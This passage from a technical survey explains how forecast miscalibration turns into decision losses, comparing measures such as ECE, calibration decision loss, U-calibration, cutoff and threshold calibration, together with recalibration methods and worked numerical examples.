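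The ECE didn't fully predict these losses. In a control run, the researchers retrained the original model on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, so it had nothing new to learn. The retrained model's ECE was 0.022, lower than in the first run with the judge's rule known, but its value under the inherited cutoff was only 12.03. The control also shows that further training can by itself lower the value by a point or more, whatever the method.

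The effect shrank or even reversed under other conditions. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, and all four counted as hazards. When Shi and colleagues removed them and retrained, the average loss under the inherited cutoff fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero across six repetitions. When they set the penalty for a hazard at nine times the reward for a success, the Bradley–Terry model did 5 to 6 points better than the second method, because its exaggerated hazard probabilities acted as a safety margin. All these results come from one simulated task with one small model, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to other systems.

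### The limits of re-tuning and ranking

Re-tuning needs cases with known outcomes, and these may be missing where the forecast is most needed. Shi and colleagues note that people turn to comparisons because true probabilities are hard to observe, but re-tuning requires that same information. In the running example, the ordinary workflow produces labels only for the answers that go to review. With the overconfident version of B, no answers go to review, so the owner gets no sign that 200 answers are wrong. Paying reviewers to check a random 100 answers would reveal the problem and cost 100. Such a check is well worth its cost here, but may not be in medicine, where an outcome can take years to appear.

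A re-tuned cutoff also serves only one decision problem. If the cost of an error changes, or another team with different costs adopts the model, someone has to tune the cutoff again. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that choosing the best cutoff for each set of costs amounts to recalibrating the scores without changing their order, then treating them as probabilities. An owner with enough labelled answers might as well recalibrate the whole scale, which would serve other users too.

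Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that recalibrating on a small or biased labelled sample can produce worse probabilities than the original ones. Something similar may have happened in the robot study, where re-tuning the cutoffs on only three families of layouts lowered the value of one model from 13.44 to 12.65.

Ranking answers correctly by confidence is also not enough when the stakes differ from case to case. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two answers. The first has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cause a loss of 100, so using it unchecked has an expected loss of 5. The second has a 30% chance of being wrong and an error would cause a loss of 10, so its expected loss is 3. The reviewer should check the first, even though the model is more confident in it. If an overconfident model gave error chances of 1% and 20%, the ranking would stay the same, but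 the expected losses would appear to be 1 and 2, and the reviewer would check the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they removed the cutoff and let the robot compare the predicted values of several pushes and choose the best one, or none. The robot's choices were 4.7 points worse with Bradley–Terry training than with the second method in one run, and 5.9 points worse in the other. The misplaced probability was greater for some pushes than for others, and the robot had no cutoff to re-tune.

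## Measuring calibration error by the losses it causes

Someone who uses an imperfectly calibrated forecast needs to know how much loss its calibration error could cause. Suppose a new batch of 1,000 answers contains 800 that are right 99% of the time and 200 that are right 81% of the time. Forecaster C is calibrated on the first group and overconfident about the second. Forecaster D is underconfident about both.

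| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for the 800 answers (99% right) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Confidence for the 200 answers (81% right) | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.096 |
| Loss if an undetected error costs 10 | 460 | 280 |
| Loss if an undetected error costs 12.5 | 300 | 1,000 |

When an error causes a loss of 10, the cutoff is 0.9. C's owner uses every answer, because even the weaker ones have a confidence of 0.91, and bears the loss from 46 errors. D's confidences are further from the truth, but they lead its owner to use the 800 answers and review the 200, which is the best plan for these two groups. When an error causes a loss of 12.5, the cutoff is 0.92 and the ranking reverses, because C's owner reviews only the weaker answers while D's owner reviews everything.

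A calibration error causes extra loss only when the cutoff lies between the stated confidence and the observed frequency. The extra loss per answer is then (A + B) times the distance from the observed frequency to the cutoff, where A and B are the losses from using a wrong answer and from reviewing a correct one. This distance can't exceed the calibration gap, so, as Rossellini and colleagues prove, the average extra loss is at most (A + B) × ECE. With the original values, A + B is 10, so C's ECE limits its owner's avoidable loss to 200 on 1,000 answers, and the actual loss is 180. D's ECE gives a limit of 960, but its owner's avoidable loss is zero.

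Another objection to the ECE, from Martin-Maroto and colleagues, is that it counts a gap of 0.05 the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95, where the gap means twice as many errors as expected. They propose the calibrated size ratio, which adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of answers. A calibrated model should score about 1, and an overconfident one more. C scores 1.22 and D scores 0.20, which correctly identifies C as more likely to let errors through. But the ratio doesn't depend on anyone's costs, so it can't show that D is the worse choice for an owner with a cutoff of 0.92.

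### The worst loss over all users

Hu and Wu (2024) measure the avoidable loss directly in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, a retitled version of their paper on swap regret. For one decision task, they take the average loss when the user accepts the forecast at face value and subtract the average loss when each stated value is replaced with its observed frequency. They call the difference the calibration fixed decision loss. With the original costs, it is 0.18 per answer for C and zero for D. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that this difference equals the user's swap regret if the user may change the response to each forecast value separately.

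The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such difference over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit on payoffs only sets the scale, since doubling all payoffs would double the loss.

Simple cutoff decisions are enough to find the worst case among infinitely many tasks, up to a constant factor. Suppose the owner also has the option of a quick check, which costs 0.2 and catches half of all errors. The best plan is then to use answers above 0.96, quick-check those between 0.84 and 0.96, and fully review the rest. Each boundary is a choice between two neighbouring actions, and A + B is 5 at each. The owner's avoidable loss is therefore five times the combined avoidable loss of two users with A + B = 1, one with a single cutoff at 0.84 and the other with a single cutoff at 0.96. On 1,000 answers, the owner's avoidable loss is 30 with C, all from the lower cutoff, and 120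 with D, all from the upper one.

The same breakdown works for any number of actions. Because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member, a complicated task can't cause a larger loss than the worst single cutoff with the same total weight. Gopalan and Hu call the single-cutoff tasks V-shaped because the user's best expected payoff forms a V when plotted against the probability.

The breakdown also gives an upper bound on the CDL. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2, and a user with A + B = 1 loses at most the ECE. The lower bound comes from a task in which the user names a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)². The best number to name is the forecast itself, and miscalibration then costs the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap. Together these give

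ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

Gopalan and Hu describe two forecasters that show how wide this range is. The first always gives 50% to an event that happens 55% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05. A user who scores 1 for a correct guess and treats 50% as a "no" is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, and the CDL is 0.10. The second spreads its forecasts evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Its ECE is also 0.05, but only about one forecast in twenty falls on the wrong side of any given user's cutoff, and the CDL is less than 0.003.

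D shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With A + B = 1, the worst cutoff for D is just above 0.91, where the loss is 0.064 per answer, only two-thirds of D's ECE. The rest of the ECE comes from the gap between 0.65 and 0.81, which affects other users, so no single user bears both losses.

### Regret against a fixed action

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, use a more lenient comparison. Their U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with bounded losses could have from following the forecast instead of taking the best fixed action, such as using every answer or reviewing every answer. When this error is low, users won't do much worse by following the forecast than by ignoring it. The researchers show that optimising one score, such as the Brier score, isn't enough to guarantee this for all users.

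C's U-calibration error is zero. At a cutoff of 0.9, its owner uses everything, which is also the best fixed action, and at every other cutoff the loss is no greater than that of the best fixed action. With D, an owner whose cutoff is 0.92 reviews everything, for a loss of 1,000, although using everything would bring a loss of only 575. C therefore does better on U-calibration, but the measure leaves out the 180 by which C's owner could have reduced the loss by treating the two groups differently. Hu and Wu point out that the U-calibration error never exceeds the CDL, and that a miscalibrated forecaster can have a U-calibration error of zero.

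A forecaster can also reduce some of these measures faster than others. Suppose someone forecasts T events in sequence, and an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that keeps the total U-calibration error to the order of √T. Hu and Wu achieve √T × log T for the stricter CDL. No method can match either rate for the ECE, whose total must grow at least as fast as about T^0.54. A forecaster can therefore protect every user from large avoidable losses sooner than it can achieve a low ECE.

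### Nearly calibrated forecasts that always mislead

The CDL and the ECE can both jump when forecasts hardly change. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.51 to events that never happen and 0.49 to an equal number that always happen. A user with a cutoff of 0.5 makes the wrong choice every time. But changing every forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make them perfectly calibrated.

The distance to calibration is the smallest average change that would make a forecast perfectly calibrated. Here it is at most 0.01, while the ECE is 0.51. Several other measures come from one formula,

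E[w(f) × (Y − f)],

where w gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1. The evaluator picks the weights that make the result as large as possible, and the measures differ in which weights they allow.

| Measure | Allowed weights | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Any | 0.51 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 1 within one interval and 0 outside it, ignoring the sign of the result | 0.255 |
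| Smooth calibration error | Any that differ by no more than the forecasts do | 0.005 |

The smooth measure has to give 0.49 and 0.51 almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel. But a user with a cutoff of 0.5 makes opposite decisions on the two forecasts, so for this user the errors add up.

Gopalan and Hu give good reasons to want a smooth measure. They argue that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% shouldn't greatly affect its score, because developers usually treat the last digits as noise. They also describe forecasts close to 0.5 whose binned ECE switches between zero and nearly 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

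But Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that a measure must be discontinuous if it limits every user's regret, including that of users with sharp cutoffs, and gives calibrated forecasts a low error. Rossellini and colleagues illustrate the consequence in a simulation, where they fitted a simple model to 100 artificial datasets and applied a cutoff of 0.35. A low ECE or cutoff calibration error went with a small avoidable loss, but the distance to calibration was a poor guide to that loss.

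A low smooth calibration error still helps users who add random noise to the forecast before acting. Gopalan and Hu report that these users' regret is at most on the order of the square root of this error. If the noise is much larger than 0.01, the user in the example is right about half the time instead of never, which is no worse than acting on a constant forecast of 0.5.

### What a finite sample can reveal

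Rossellini and colleagues call a measure actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. The ECE and the CDL are actionable, but they aren't testable when confidence varies continuously.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show why the two aims conflict in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. In their example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a sample has a different value, so someone with hindsight could match each value to the outcome that followed. The CDL calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero. Any measure that limits the regret of every user who takes forecasts at face value must fail in the same way. Researchers have avoided this problem either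 by comparing the user with a restricted set of rules or by changing how the user reads the forecast.

Cutoff calibration error takes the first route. Rossellini and colleagues define it as the largest error over any interval of forecasts, weighted by the share of cases in the interval:

sup over intervals I of |E[(Y − f) × 1{f ∈ I}]|.

For the three-value model in the first section, this measure is 0.03, compared with an ECE of 0.04. It is lower because the overconfidence at 0.95 and 0.80 partly offsets the underconfidence at 0.60 in any interval that contains all three values. In general, the measure is at most the ECE and at least one-ninth of the squared distance to calibration.

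If A + B = 1, the loss of a user who takes the forecast at face value exceeds that of the best monotone rule by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone rule never switches back to review as confidence rises, so with two actions it just means choosing a different cutoff. Rossellini and colleagues consider this comparison fair because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

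They also prove that the value measured on n cases is, with 95% probability, within about 22.4/√n of the true value. For 1,000 answers this margin is 0.71, which is too wide to be useful, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million answers. The bound holds for any model and any population, so typical errors are probably much smaller. Even so, proving that the value can be estimated doesn't guarantee that a small audit can certify a model.

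Bairaktari and colleagues object that a monotone comparison detects forecasts that are generally too high or too low, but not general overconfidence or underconfidence. This seems too strong, because pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle corrects overconfidence and is a monotone change. The comparison does miss errors that put cases in the wrong order, for example if answers at 0.901 confidence are right more often than answers at 0.902.

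In 2025, Gopalan and colleagues worked out which limits on the comparison make the CDL testable. The number of labelled cases required depends on how many patterns of "use" and "review" the allowed corrections can produce. Monotone corrections produce few patterns, as do rules that use answers within a small, fixed number of separate intervals. Both kinds are testable, and the researchers give efficient algorithms for them. No finite sample is enough to test against all corrections that change gradually with the forecast. Such a correction can stay near the cutoff and cross it slightly between one answer and the next, so every pattern is possible.

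Their results also support a common recalibration method from 1955, Pool Adjacent Violators. It sorts the cases by confidence and computes the observed frequency at each confidence value. It then merges neighboring values whenever the lower one has the higher frequency, until the frequencies never fall as confidence rises. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its correction is close to the best monotone correction for every bounded loss function at once. A provider can therefore apply it without knowing the users' loss functions.

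Bairaktari and colleagues take the second route. They keep every alternative rule in the comparison, but have the user round the forecast before taking it at face value. The simplest version rounds each forecast down to one of about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values, where T is the sample size, then takes twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. With 1,000 answers, the values are 0.1 apart. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, uses more refined rounding, and its estimation error shrinks at close to the best possible rate.

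The user has full control over rounding, but it can discard useful information. If C's owner rounds down to the nearest tenth, 0.99 and 0.91 both become 0.9. The rounded forecast no longer separates the two groups, so the owner uses every answer and loses 460, with no regret by this standard.

### Whether misreporting can improve the score

A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities can't get a noticeably better score by reporting something else. Qiao and Zhao show that U-calibration is not truthful. Suppose half of T events have a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. If the forecaster reports these numbers, chance will push the observed frequencies slightly above or below them, and some user with a cutoff nearby will have regret. The total error grows as √T. If the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the error is almost always zero, because chance will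 hardly ever move the frequencies as far as 0.4 or 0.6.

This hedging harms users. Someone with a cutoff of 0.3 now takes the wrong action for half of the events. U-calibration doesn't count this loss, because the best fixed action for this user is to act every time, and the hedged forecasts already lead them to do that. The reward for hedging is small in a long series, since an error of √T over 10,000 forecasts is about 0.01 per forecast, but it could still affect a comparison between two good forecasters.

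A forecaster can also use later forecasts to make up for earlier bad luck. If the first half of a series consists of fair coin flips and the second half of certain outcomes, reporting 5/8 for the flips and continuing with 5/8 until the errors balance out gives a lower error than reporting the true probabilities. Scoring a random subset of the forecasts removes most of this advantage, because the forecaster can't balance the errors within that subset, but it doesn't prevent hedging.

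Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can protect every user, give a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins, and be truthful in every situation. Their proof uses an opponent who sets each event's probability extremely close to 0.5 and adjusts it after every outcome. This lets the opponent ensure that the events that occur have slightly lower probabilities than those that don't. An honest forecaster then ends up like the one who said 0.49 and 0.51, while one who always says 0.5 gets a low error.

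The opponent's strategy needs perfect precision, so a little random variation in the true probabilities defeats it. For that case Qiao and Zhao propose subsampled step calibration, which takes a random subset of the forecasts and finds the largest total error among those at or below any cutoff. It protects users with any bounded loss function, and an honest forecaster's error is within a modest factor of the lowest achievable, where the factor depends on the amount of variation. Without the random subset, it is within a factor of two of cutoff calibration error summed over all forecasts, because the total error in any interval is the difference between the totals at or below two cutoffs.

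## Calibration for one known loss or cutoff

An owner who knows how much they would lose in each outcome needs much less than full calibration to predict their average loss. The confidences only have to be right on average over each group of answers the owner treats the same way. This is easier to achieve, but the owner can still make bad decisions.

### One cutoff

Take a rule that uses answers at or above a cutoff and reviews the rest. The loss that the forecast predicts for the rule differs from the loss that occurs by

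Σ [ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)] × E[(f − Y) × 1{the rule chooses a}],

where the sum runs over the two actions. The size of this difference is the loss estimation gap. The first factor is how much the outcome matters once the owner has chosen action a. The second is the total error of the forecasts in the group of answers that get this action.

In the running example, whether an answer is right changes the loss from using it by 10 but doesn't change the loss from reviewing it. Only the used answers therefore affect the gap, and even if every confidence below the cutoff were wrong, that wouldn't make the estimate wrong. The reviewed answers would also matter if, for example, reviewers took longer over wrong answers than over right ones. For the estimate to be correct under every loss function with the same cutoff, the average forecast must equal the observed frequency on each side of the cutoff.

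With a single loss function, errors in the estimated loss for reviewed answers and for used answers can cancel out. Suppose reviewing a wrong answer adds 3 to the loss and reviewing a right one adds 1, while using a wrong answer adds 10 more than using a right one. Fifty more wrong answers than expected among those reviewed would raise the loss by 100, and ten fewer than expected among those used would lower it by 100, so the estimate of the total loss would still be correct.

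Forecasts have loss-specific calibration if they correctly predict the average loss of one known decision problem. Zhao and colleagues' definition covers a set of loss functions that the forecaster chooses and advertises to users, and loss-specific calibration is the case where that set contains one loss function. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) uses a stricter condition for a finite set of known loss functions. For each loss function and each action, the forecasts must match the outcomes on average over the cases where that action is the face-value choice. With two actions and one loss function, the forecasts must match the outcomes on average on each side of the cutoff.

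*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) calls the single-loss requirement "extremely weak". A system could meet it without stating any probabilities, by recommending an action for each case and estimating a loss that is right on average.

They also discuss the Dropout Early Warning System in Wisconsin's public schools, which predicts each student's chance of graduating on time. Officials sort the students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The average prediction in these categories doesn't match the graduation rate, so officials can't rely on the predictions to work out the loss from their decisions. But students in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the others, so the categories can still help officials decide who needs support.

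### A correct estimate and a bad decision

The owner can estimate the loss correctly and still not make the best choice. Suppose the owner uses 800 answers without review at the original cutoff of 0.9.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Observed frequency | Predicted loss if used | Actual loss if used | Loss if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 400 | 0.88 | 320 | 480 | 400 |
| 0.96 | 400 | 1.00 | 160 | 0 | 400 |
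| All | 800 | 0.94 | 480 | 480 | 800 |

The average confidence and the observed frequency are both 0.94, so the predicted loss of 480 equals the actual loss. But the answers at 0.92 are right less than 90% of the time, so the owner should have escalated them. Reviewing those 400 answers and using the other 400 would have reduced the total loss to 400. The calibration fixed decision loss from the previous section would be 80, the avoidable part of the loss, while the loss estimation gap is zero.

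The estimate also depends on how many answers have each confidence level. If the next batch has 600 answers at 0.92 and 200 at 0.96, with the same observed frequencies, the predicted loss is 560 but the actual loss is 720. The overconfidence at 0.92 and the underconfidence at 0.96 cancelled out in the first batch only because the two groups were the same size.

### Matching at every cutoff

The problem would appear for a second user with a different cutoff. If an undetected error causes this user a loss of 20, the cutoff is 0.95, so the user reviews the 400 answers at 0.92 and uses the 400 at 0.96. The predicted loss from the used answers is 320, but the actual loss is 0 because none of them is wrong.

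Requiring a match at every cutoff rules out all errors of this kind. Derr and colleagues consider users who lose only when they make a mistake. A user with cutoff q loses q by using a wrong answer and 1 − q by reviewing a right one. They prove that a model with finitely many confidence values predicts all these users' losses correctly if and only if it is fully calibrated.

The proof starts with a user whose cutoff is above zero but below every stated confidence. This user uses every answer, so the predicted loss is correct only if the average confidence equals the fraction of answers that are correct. Once that holds, any other user's predicted loss is correct only if average confidence also matches accuracy on each side of that user's cutoff. Subtracting the totals for answers below 0.92, for example, from the totals for answers at or below 0.92 then shows that confidence matches accuracy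 at 0.92 itself.

Zhao and colleagues had published a version of this result, but their proof relied on users who might follow a rule that didn't suit their loss function. Derr and colleagues' proof requires only users who act as if the forecast were correct.

The equivalence is weaker when the match is only approximate. Suppose a model uses 50 confidence values equally often, and its errors alternate between 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low. Its ECE is 0.02, but the total error at or below any cutoff, weighted by how often each value is used, is never more than 0.0004 because neighbouring errors cancel. *Panprediction* (2025) uses the name "step calibration" for a requirement that limits only these totals. Full calibration can take more data than training a model to minimise a loss directly, which is one reason to look for conditions that are easier to meet.

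Errors that don't cancel do cause losses. Cutoff calibration error limits how much a user could reduce their loss by moving their cutoff. Gopalan and colleagues show that, conversely, some user could adjust the forecasts without changing their order and avoid a loss of at least a constant multiple of the error's square.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression, the fit that Pool Adjacent Violators computes, reduces cutoff calibration error towards zero as the amount of data grows, whatever the population. Platt scaling, another popular recalibration method, doesn't guarantee this. It fits a logistic curve to the relationship between stated confidence and outcome. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case with four forecast values in which Platt scaling leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because the observed frequencies don't follow a logistic curve.

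### Forecasts of a quantity

Some decisions depend on whether a quantity will be above or below a cutoff. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that schedules a new patient for a procedure if a current patient is likely to leave soon. A model predicts a probability distribution over each current patient's length of stay. Let F(y) be the probability it gives to a stay of at most y days.

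The usual standard for such forecasts is average calibration:

Pr[F(Y) ≤ c] = c for every c between 0 and 1.

Here Y is the actual length of stay, and F(Y) is its position within the patient's forecast. A position of 0.1 means the stay was much shorter than forecast, and 0.9 means it was much longer. Average calibration requires these positions to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all patients.

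Suppose a model forecasts how long 1,000 patients will stay. For half of them, it forecasts 0 to 4 days, with every length in that range equally likely, but their actual stays are spread evenly over 2 to 4 days. For the other half, it forecasts 4 to 8 days in the same way, but their actual stays are spread evenly over 4 to 6 days. The first group's stays all fall in the upper half of their forecast range, and the second group's all fall in the lower half. Across both groups, the stays' positions within their forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forecasts pass the calibration check. Yet the model gives a patient in the first group a 25% chance of staying past day 3, when the true chance is 50%.

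This error can lead to large losses. Suppose the hospital loses 2 if it books a new patient into a bed that is still occupied after day 3, and 1 if it leaves a bed unbooked that turns out to be free. Booking is the better choice when the current patient has at most a one-third chance of still being there. The hospital therefore books the 500 beds in the first group and expects to lose 250. It actually loses 500, twice what it would have lost by booking none of them.

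### Threshold calibration

Sahoo and colleagues propose checking the positions separately on each side of every possible cutoff. A forecaster has threshold calibration if

Pr[F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α] = c for every y₀, every α and every c.

The condition F(y₀) ≤ α selects the patients with at most an α chance of leaving by day y₀. A cutoff rule takes one action for these patients and the other for everyone else. Sahoo and colleagues show that if the positions are evenly spread among the selected patients at every cutoff, they are also evenly spread among the rest.

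The forecasts in the example fail this test. The patients given at most a 50% chance of leaving by day 3 are the second group, and all their stays fall in the lower half of their forecasts.

The main theorem concerns users who choose between two actions and whose loss depends only on their choice and on whether the outcome is above or below some level y₀. It states that threshold calibration is necessary and sufficient for the loss estimation gap to be zero under all such loss functions and all cutoff rules.

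The condition helps because the positions are also evenly spread among all patients to whom a threshold-calibrated model gives the same chance of leaving by day 3, say 75%. Subtracting one selected group from another shows this, as in the yes/no case. So 75% of these patients have stays in the lowest three-quarters of their own forecasts, which for them means leaving by day 3. The hospital can therefore correctly predict how many beds will be wrongly booked and how many will be needlessly empty. The total loss is each number multiplied by the loss per bed for that kind of error, added together.

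This also makes F(3) a fully calibrated probability of leaving by day 3. The hospital has no regret compared with any other rule that uses only this probability, but a rule that also uses the rest of the distribution might do better.

Threshold calibration is stronger than average calibration and weaker than distribution calibration. All three require the positions to be evenly spread, but within different groups.

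| Notion | Groups it checks |
|---|---|
| Average calibration | All cases together |
| Threshold calibration | The cases on each side of every cutoff |
| Distribution calibration | The cases that share exactly the same forecast distribution |

Distribution calibration also guarantees a zero loss estimation gap, but it's hard to achieve with real data. A model that predicts both an expected stay and a degree of uncertainty will rarely give two patients exactly the same distribution. Threshold calibration pools different forecasts on each side of a cutoff, so it usually has more cases to learn from.

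### The recalibration algorithm

Sahoo and colleagues give an algorithm that turns an uncalibrated forecaster into a threshold-calibrated one. The algorithm needs a measure of how far the forecasts are from threshold calibration at a given cutoff, called the threshold calibration error. For each side of the cutoff, they take the absolute difference between c and the share of cases whose position is at most c, and average it over all values of c. The error is the sum of the two averages. In the hospital example, a cutoff that separates the two groups of patients has an error of 0.25 on each side, or 0.5 in total.

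In each round, the algorithm searches for the level y₀ and probability α with the largest error. It splits the cases into those with F(y₀) at or below α and those above it, then uses isotonic regression to recalibrate each part until its positions are evenly spread. It repeats these steps until no cutoff has an error above a chosen tolerance ε.

One round is enough in the example. For the first group, recalibration shifts all the probability from the unused lower half of each forecast to the upper half, so "0 to 4 days" becomes "2 to 4 days". For the second group, "4 to 8 days" becomes "4 to 6 days". With real data, a correction for one cutoff can change which cases fall on each side of another, so the algorithm may need many rounds. This approach comes from methods for multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases.

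Sahoo and colleagues prove that the process takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the tolerance ε could require four times as many. The number of rounds is limited because each one reduces the squared distance between the forecast and true distributions by at least ε², and this distance can't fall below zero.

This guarantee covers either an ideal case with unlimited data or the sample used for recalibration. It doesn't establish how accurate the forecasts will be on new cases. The error measure also gives both sides of a cutoff equal weight, however few cases one side contains, so in a small sample the "worst" cutoff may rank worst mostly by chance.

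### Results on hospital stays, wealth and benchmark data

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether the corrections carry over to new cases by running the algorithm on six datasets and measuring the results on held-out data. With MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients, they forecast length of stay from laboratory values at admission. With data from the Demographic and Health Surveys, they forecast a region's wealth from satellite images, so that a user could send aid to regions below a chosen wealth level. The other four were standard datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository.

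The forecasts came from two types of neural network. One produced only Gaussian distributions, and the other produced more flexible mixtures of Gaussian and Laplace distributions. For each type, the researchers compared the original forecasts with versions recalibrated for average, threshold or distribution calibration.

The researchers simulated users with 50 different outcome levels and 50 different cost ratios. Each user's costs for the two kinds of mistake added up to 10. They recorded both the loss from taking each forecast at face value and the loss estimation gap averaged over a range of cutoff rules.

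With Gaussian forecasts, threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than the other methods did, across outcome levels and cost ratios. On the UCI protein data, average calibration slightly reduced the gap at some outcome levels and increased it at others. On the hospital data, an average-calibrated forecaster underestimated the loss for some cutoff rules and overestimated it for others.

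None of the methods changed the actual losses much. Threshold calibration mainly gave users a better idea of the losses to expect from their decisions. This can help a hospital decide whether a rule is safe to adopt, even if the rule performs no better than before.

The flexible forecasts started with smaller gaps and lower losses than the Gaussian ones. Threshold calibration reduced the gaps further and left the losses similar or lower. Distribution calibration, in theory the strongest of the three conditions, increased both the gaps and the losses on the hospital and protein data and on three of the other datasets. It was the worst choice here, at least with the method and amount of data used. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few recalibration cases had similar forecast distributions, so the corrections didn't carry over to new data.

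Threshold calibration can't make up for a model that has little information. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives every case the overall distribution of outcomes is already threshold-calibrated, so their algorithm would leave it unchanged. In the hospital example, this forecaster would predict a stay of 2 to 6 days for every patient.

For decisions about day 4, the hospital would do better with the original forecasts. They fail threshold calibration, but they correctly separate the 500 patients who leave by day 4 from the 500 who stay longer.

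### Training on the decision loss

A developer who knows the user's losses can also build them into training, so that the model learns to choose the action directly. This is called cost-sensitive learning. In the running example, the training penalty would be 10 for each wrong answer used and 1 for each review. Given enough labelled answers, the model could learn to review the 400 answers at 0.92 in the earlier table, which would cut the loss from 480 to 400.

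This approach suits a decision that stays the same, especially when the model can't capture the true probabilities well. Gopalan and Hu explain that training finds the forecaster closest to the truth among those the model can represent, and that the loss function determines what counts as close. A squared loss penalises errors at all probabilities, while the decision-maker's loss penalises only errors that lead to the wrong action.

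The disadvantage appears when the costs change. If an undetected error later costs only 5, the trained model will still send those 400 answers for review, at a cost of 400, although using them unreviewed would now cost 240. An owner with a recalibrated confidence of 0.88 would only have to lower the cutoff to 0.8 to use them. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) makes the same comparison between calibration and cost-sensitive learning.

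There are options between these two. Sahoo and colleagues mention an earlier method by Hernández-Orallo that leaves the trained model unchanged and converts each forecast distribution into a single number suited to a known loss function. A user with different costs would need a new conversion. Threshold recalibration instead produces a new distribution, which works for any cost ratio and any outcome level.

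An owner can also keep the forecasts and re-tune the cutoff. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a test of this on Jev, a language model that detects alignment failures in AI systems. Jev's probabilities had an ECE of 0.047 over all benchmarks together, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Perfect calibration would have given about 0.074 on samples of that size. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability typically differed from the true share of failures by 0.125.

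F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real failures with the share of real failures that get flagged. Replacing a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one fitted to each benchmark's labels raised the median F1 of Jev's decisions from 0.706 to 0.822. With only ten labelled cases, the fitted cutoff still reached 0.793. But on validated labels, the fixed cutoff scored 0.721 and the fitted one 0.694, so part of the original gain may have come from fitting the cutoff to errors or quirks in the labels.

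The fitted cutoffs don't measure miscalibration directly either. F1 isn't an average of separate costs for each case, so the formula A/(A + B) doesn't apply. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the best cutoff for F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach, which is about 0.42 for Jev. The median best cutoff was 0.35.

A simpler way to predict the loss of a fixed rule is to average the losses it causes on a fresh sample of labelled cases. This works for any model, calibrated or not. For the 800 used answers in the earlier table, an estimate from a sample of the same size would typically be off by six or seven errors, or about 65 units out of 480.

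Sahoo and colleagues consider a different user, who has inputs for new cases but too few outcomes to train a model or test a rule. A hospital in this position could use a threshold-calibrated model from an outside provider to compare the expected losses of booking for day 3 and day 4, or to see how those losses change if the cost of an occupied bed doubles. The provider still needs outcomes from similar patients to recalibrate the model.

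## Decision calibration for many possible users

Full calibration serves every user of a forecast, but with more than two outcomes it takes far more data than most providers have. Decision calibration is meant to give nearly the same protection to every user who chooses among a small number of actions.

### Full calibration with many outcomes

Suppose a model sorts images of skin lesions into C classes. Its forecast for an image is a list of C probabilities that add up to 1, written q = (q₁, …, q_C). Full calibration, which papers on this subject call distribution calibration, requires that

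Pr[Y = c | forecast = q] = q_c for every class c and every list q.

Checking this directly takes several images for each list. If the model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.1, there are 11 possible lists with two classes, 66 with three and 8,008 with seven.

*Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error* (2025) cites a proof that, for a natural measure of the distance to calibration, testing whether a given model is perfectly calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in C. The difficulty comes from working with an informative model, since a provider could easily achieve full calibration with a useless forecast that gives every image the overall class frequencies. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) accordingly describes the known exponential bounds as mainly about improving a given model without raising its squared error.

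Most providers settle for weaker forms of calibration. Top-answer calibration, also called confidence calibration, concerns only the class with the highest probability. Among the cases where that probability is v, the top class must be right with frequency v. This is the usual notion for language models and the one used in the running example. Classwise calibration applies the same requirement to each class separately, so that melanoma, for example, occurs in 10% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 10%.

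### The definition

Zhao and colleagues start from the losses instead. Their definition takes a class of loss functions and a class of decision rules. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for these classes if, for every loss function ℓ and every rule δ with the same set of actions,

E[ℓ(δ(q), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(q), Y)].

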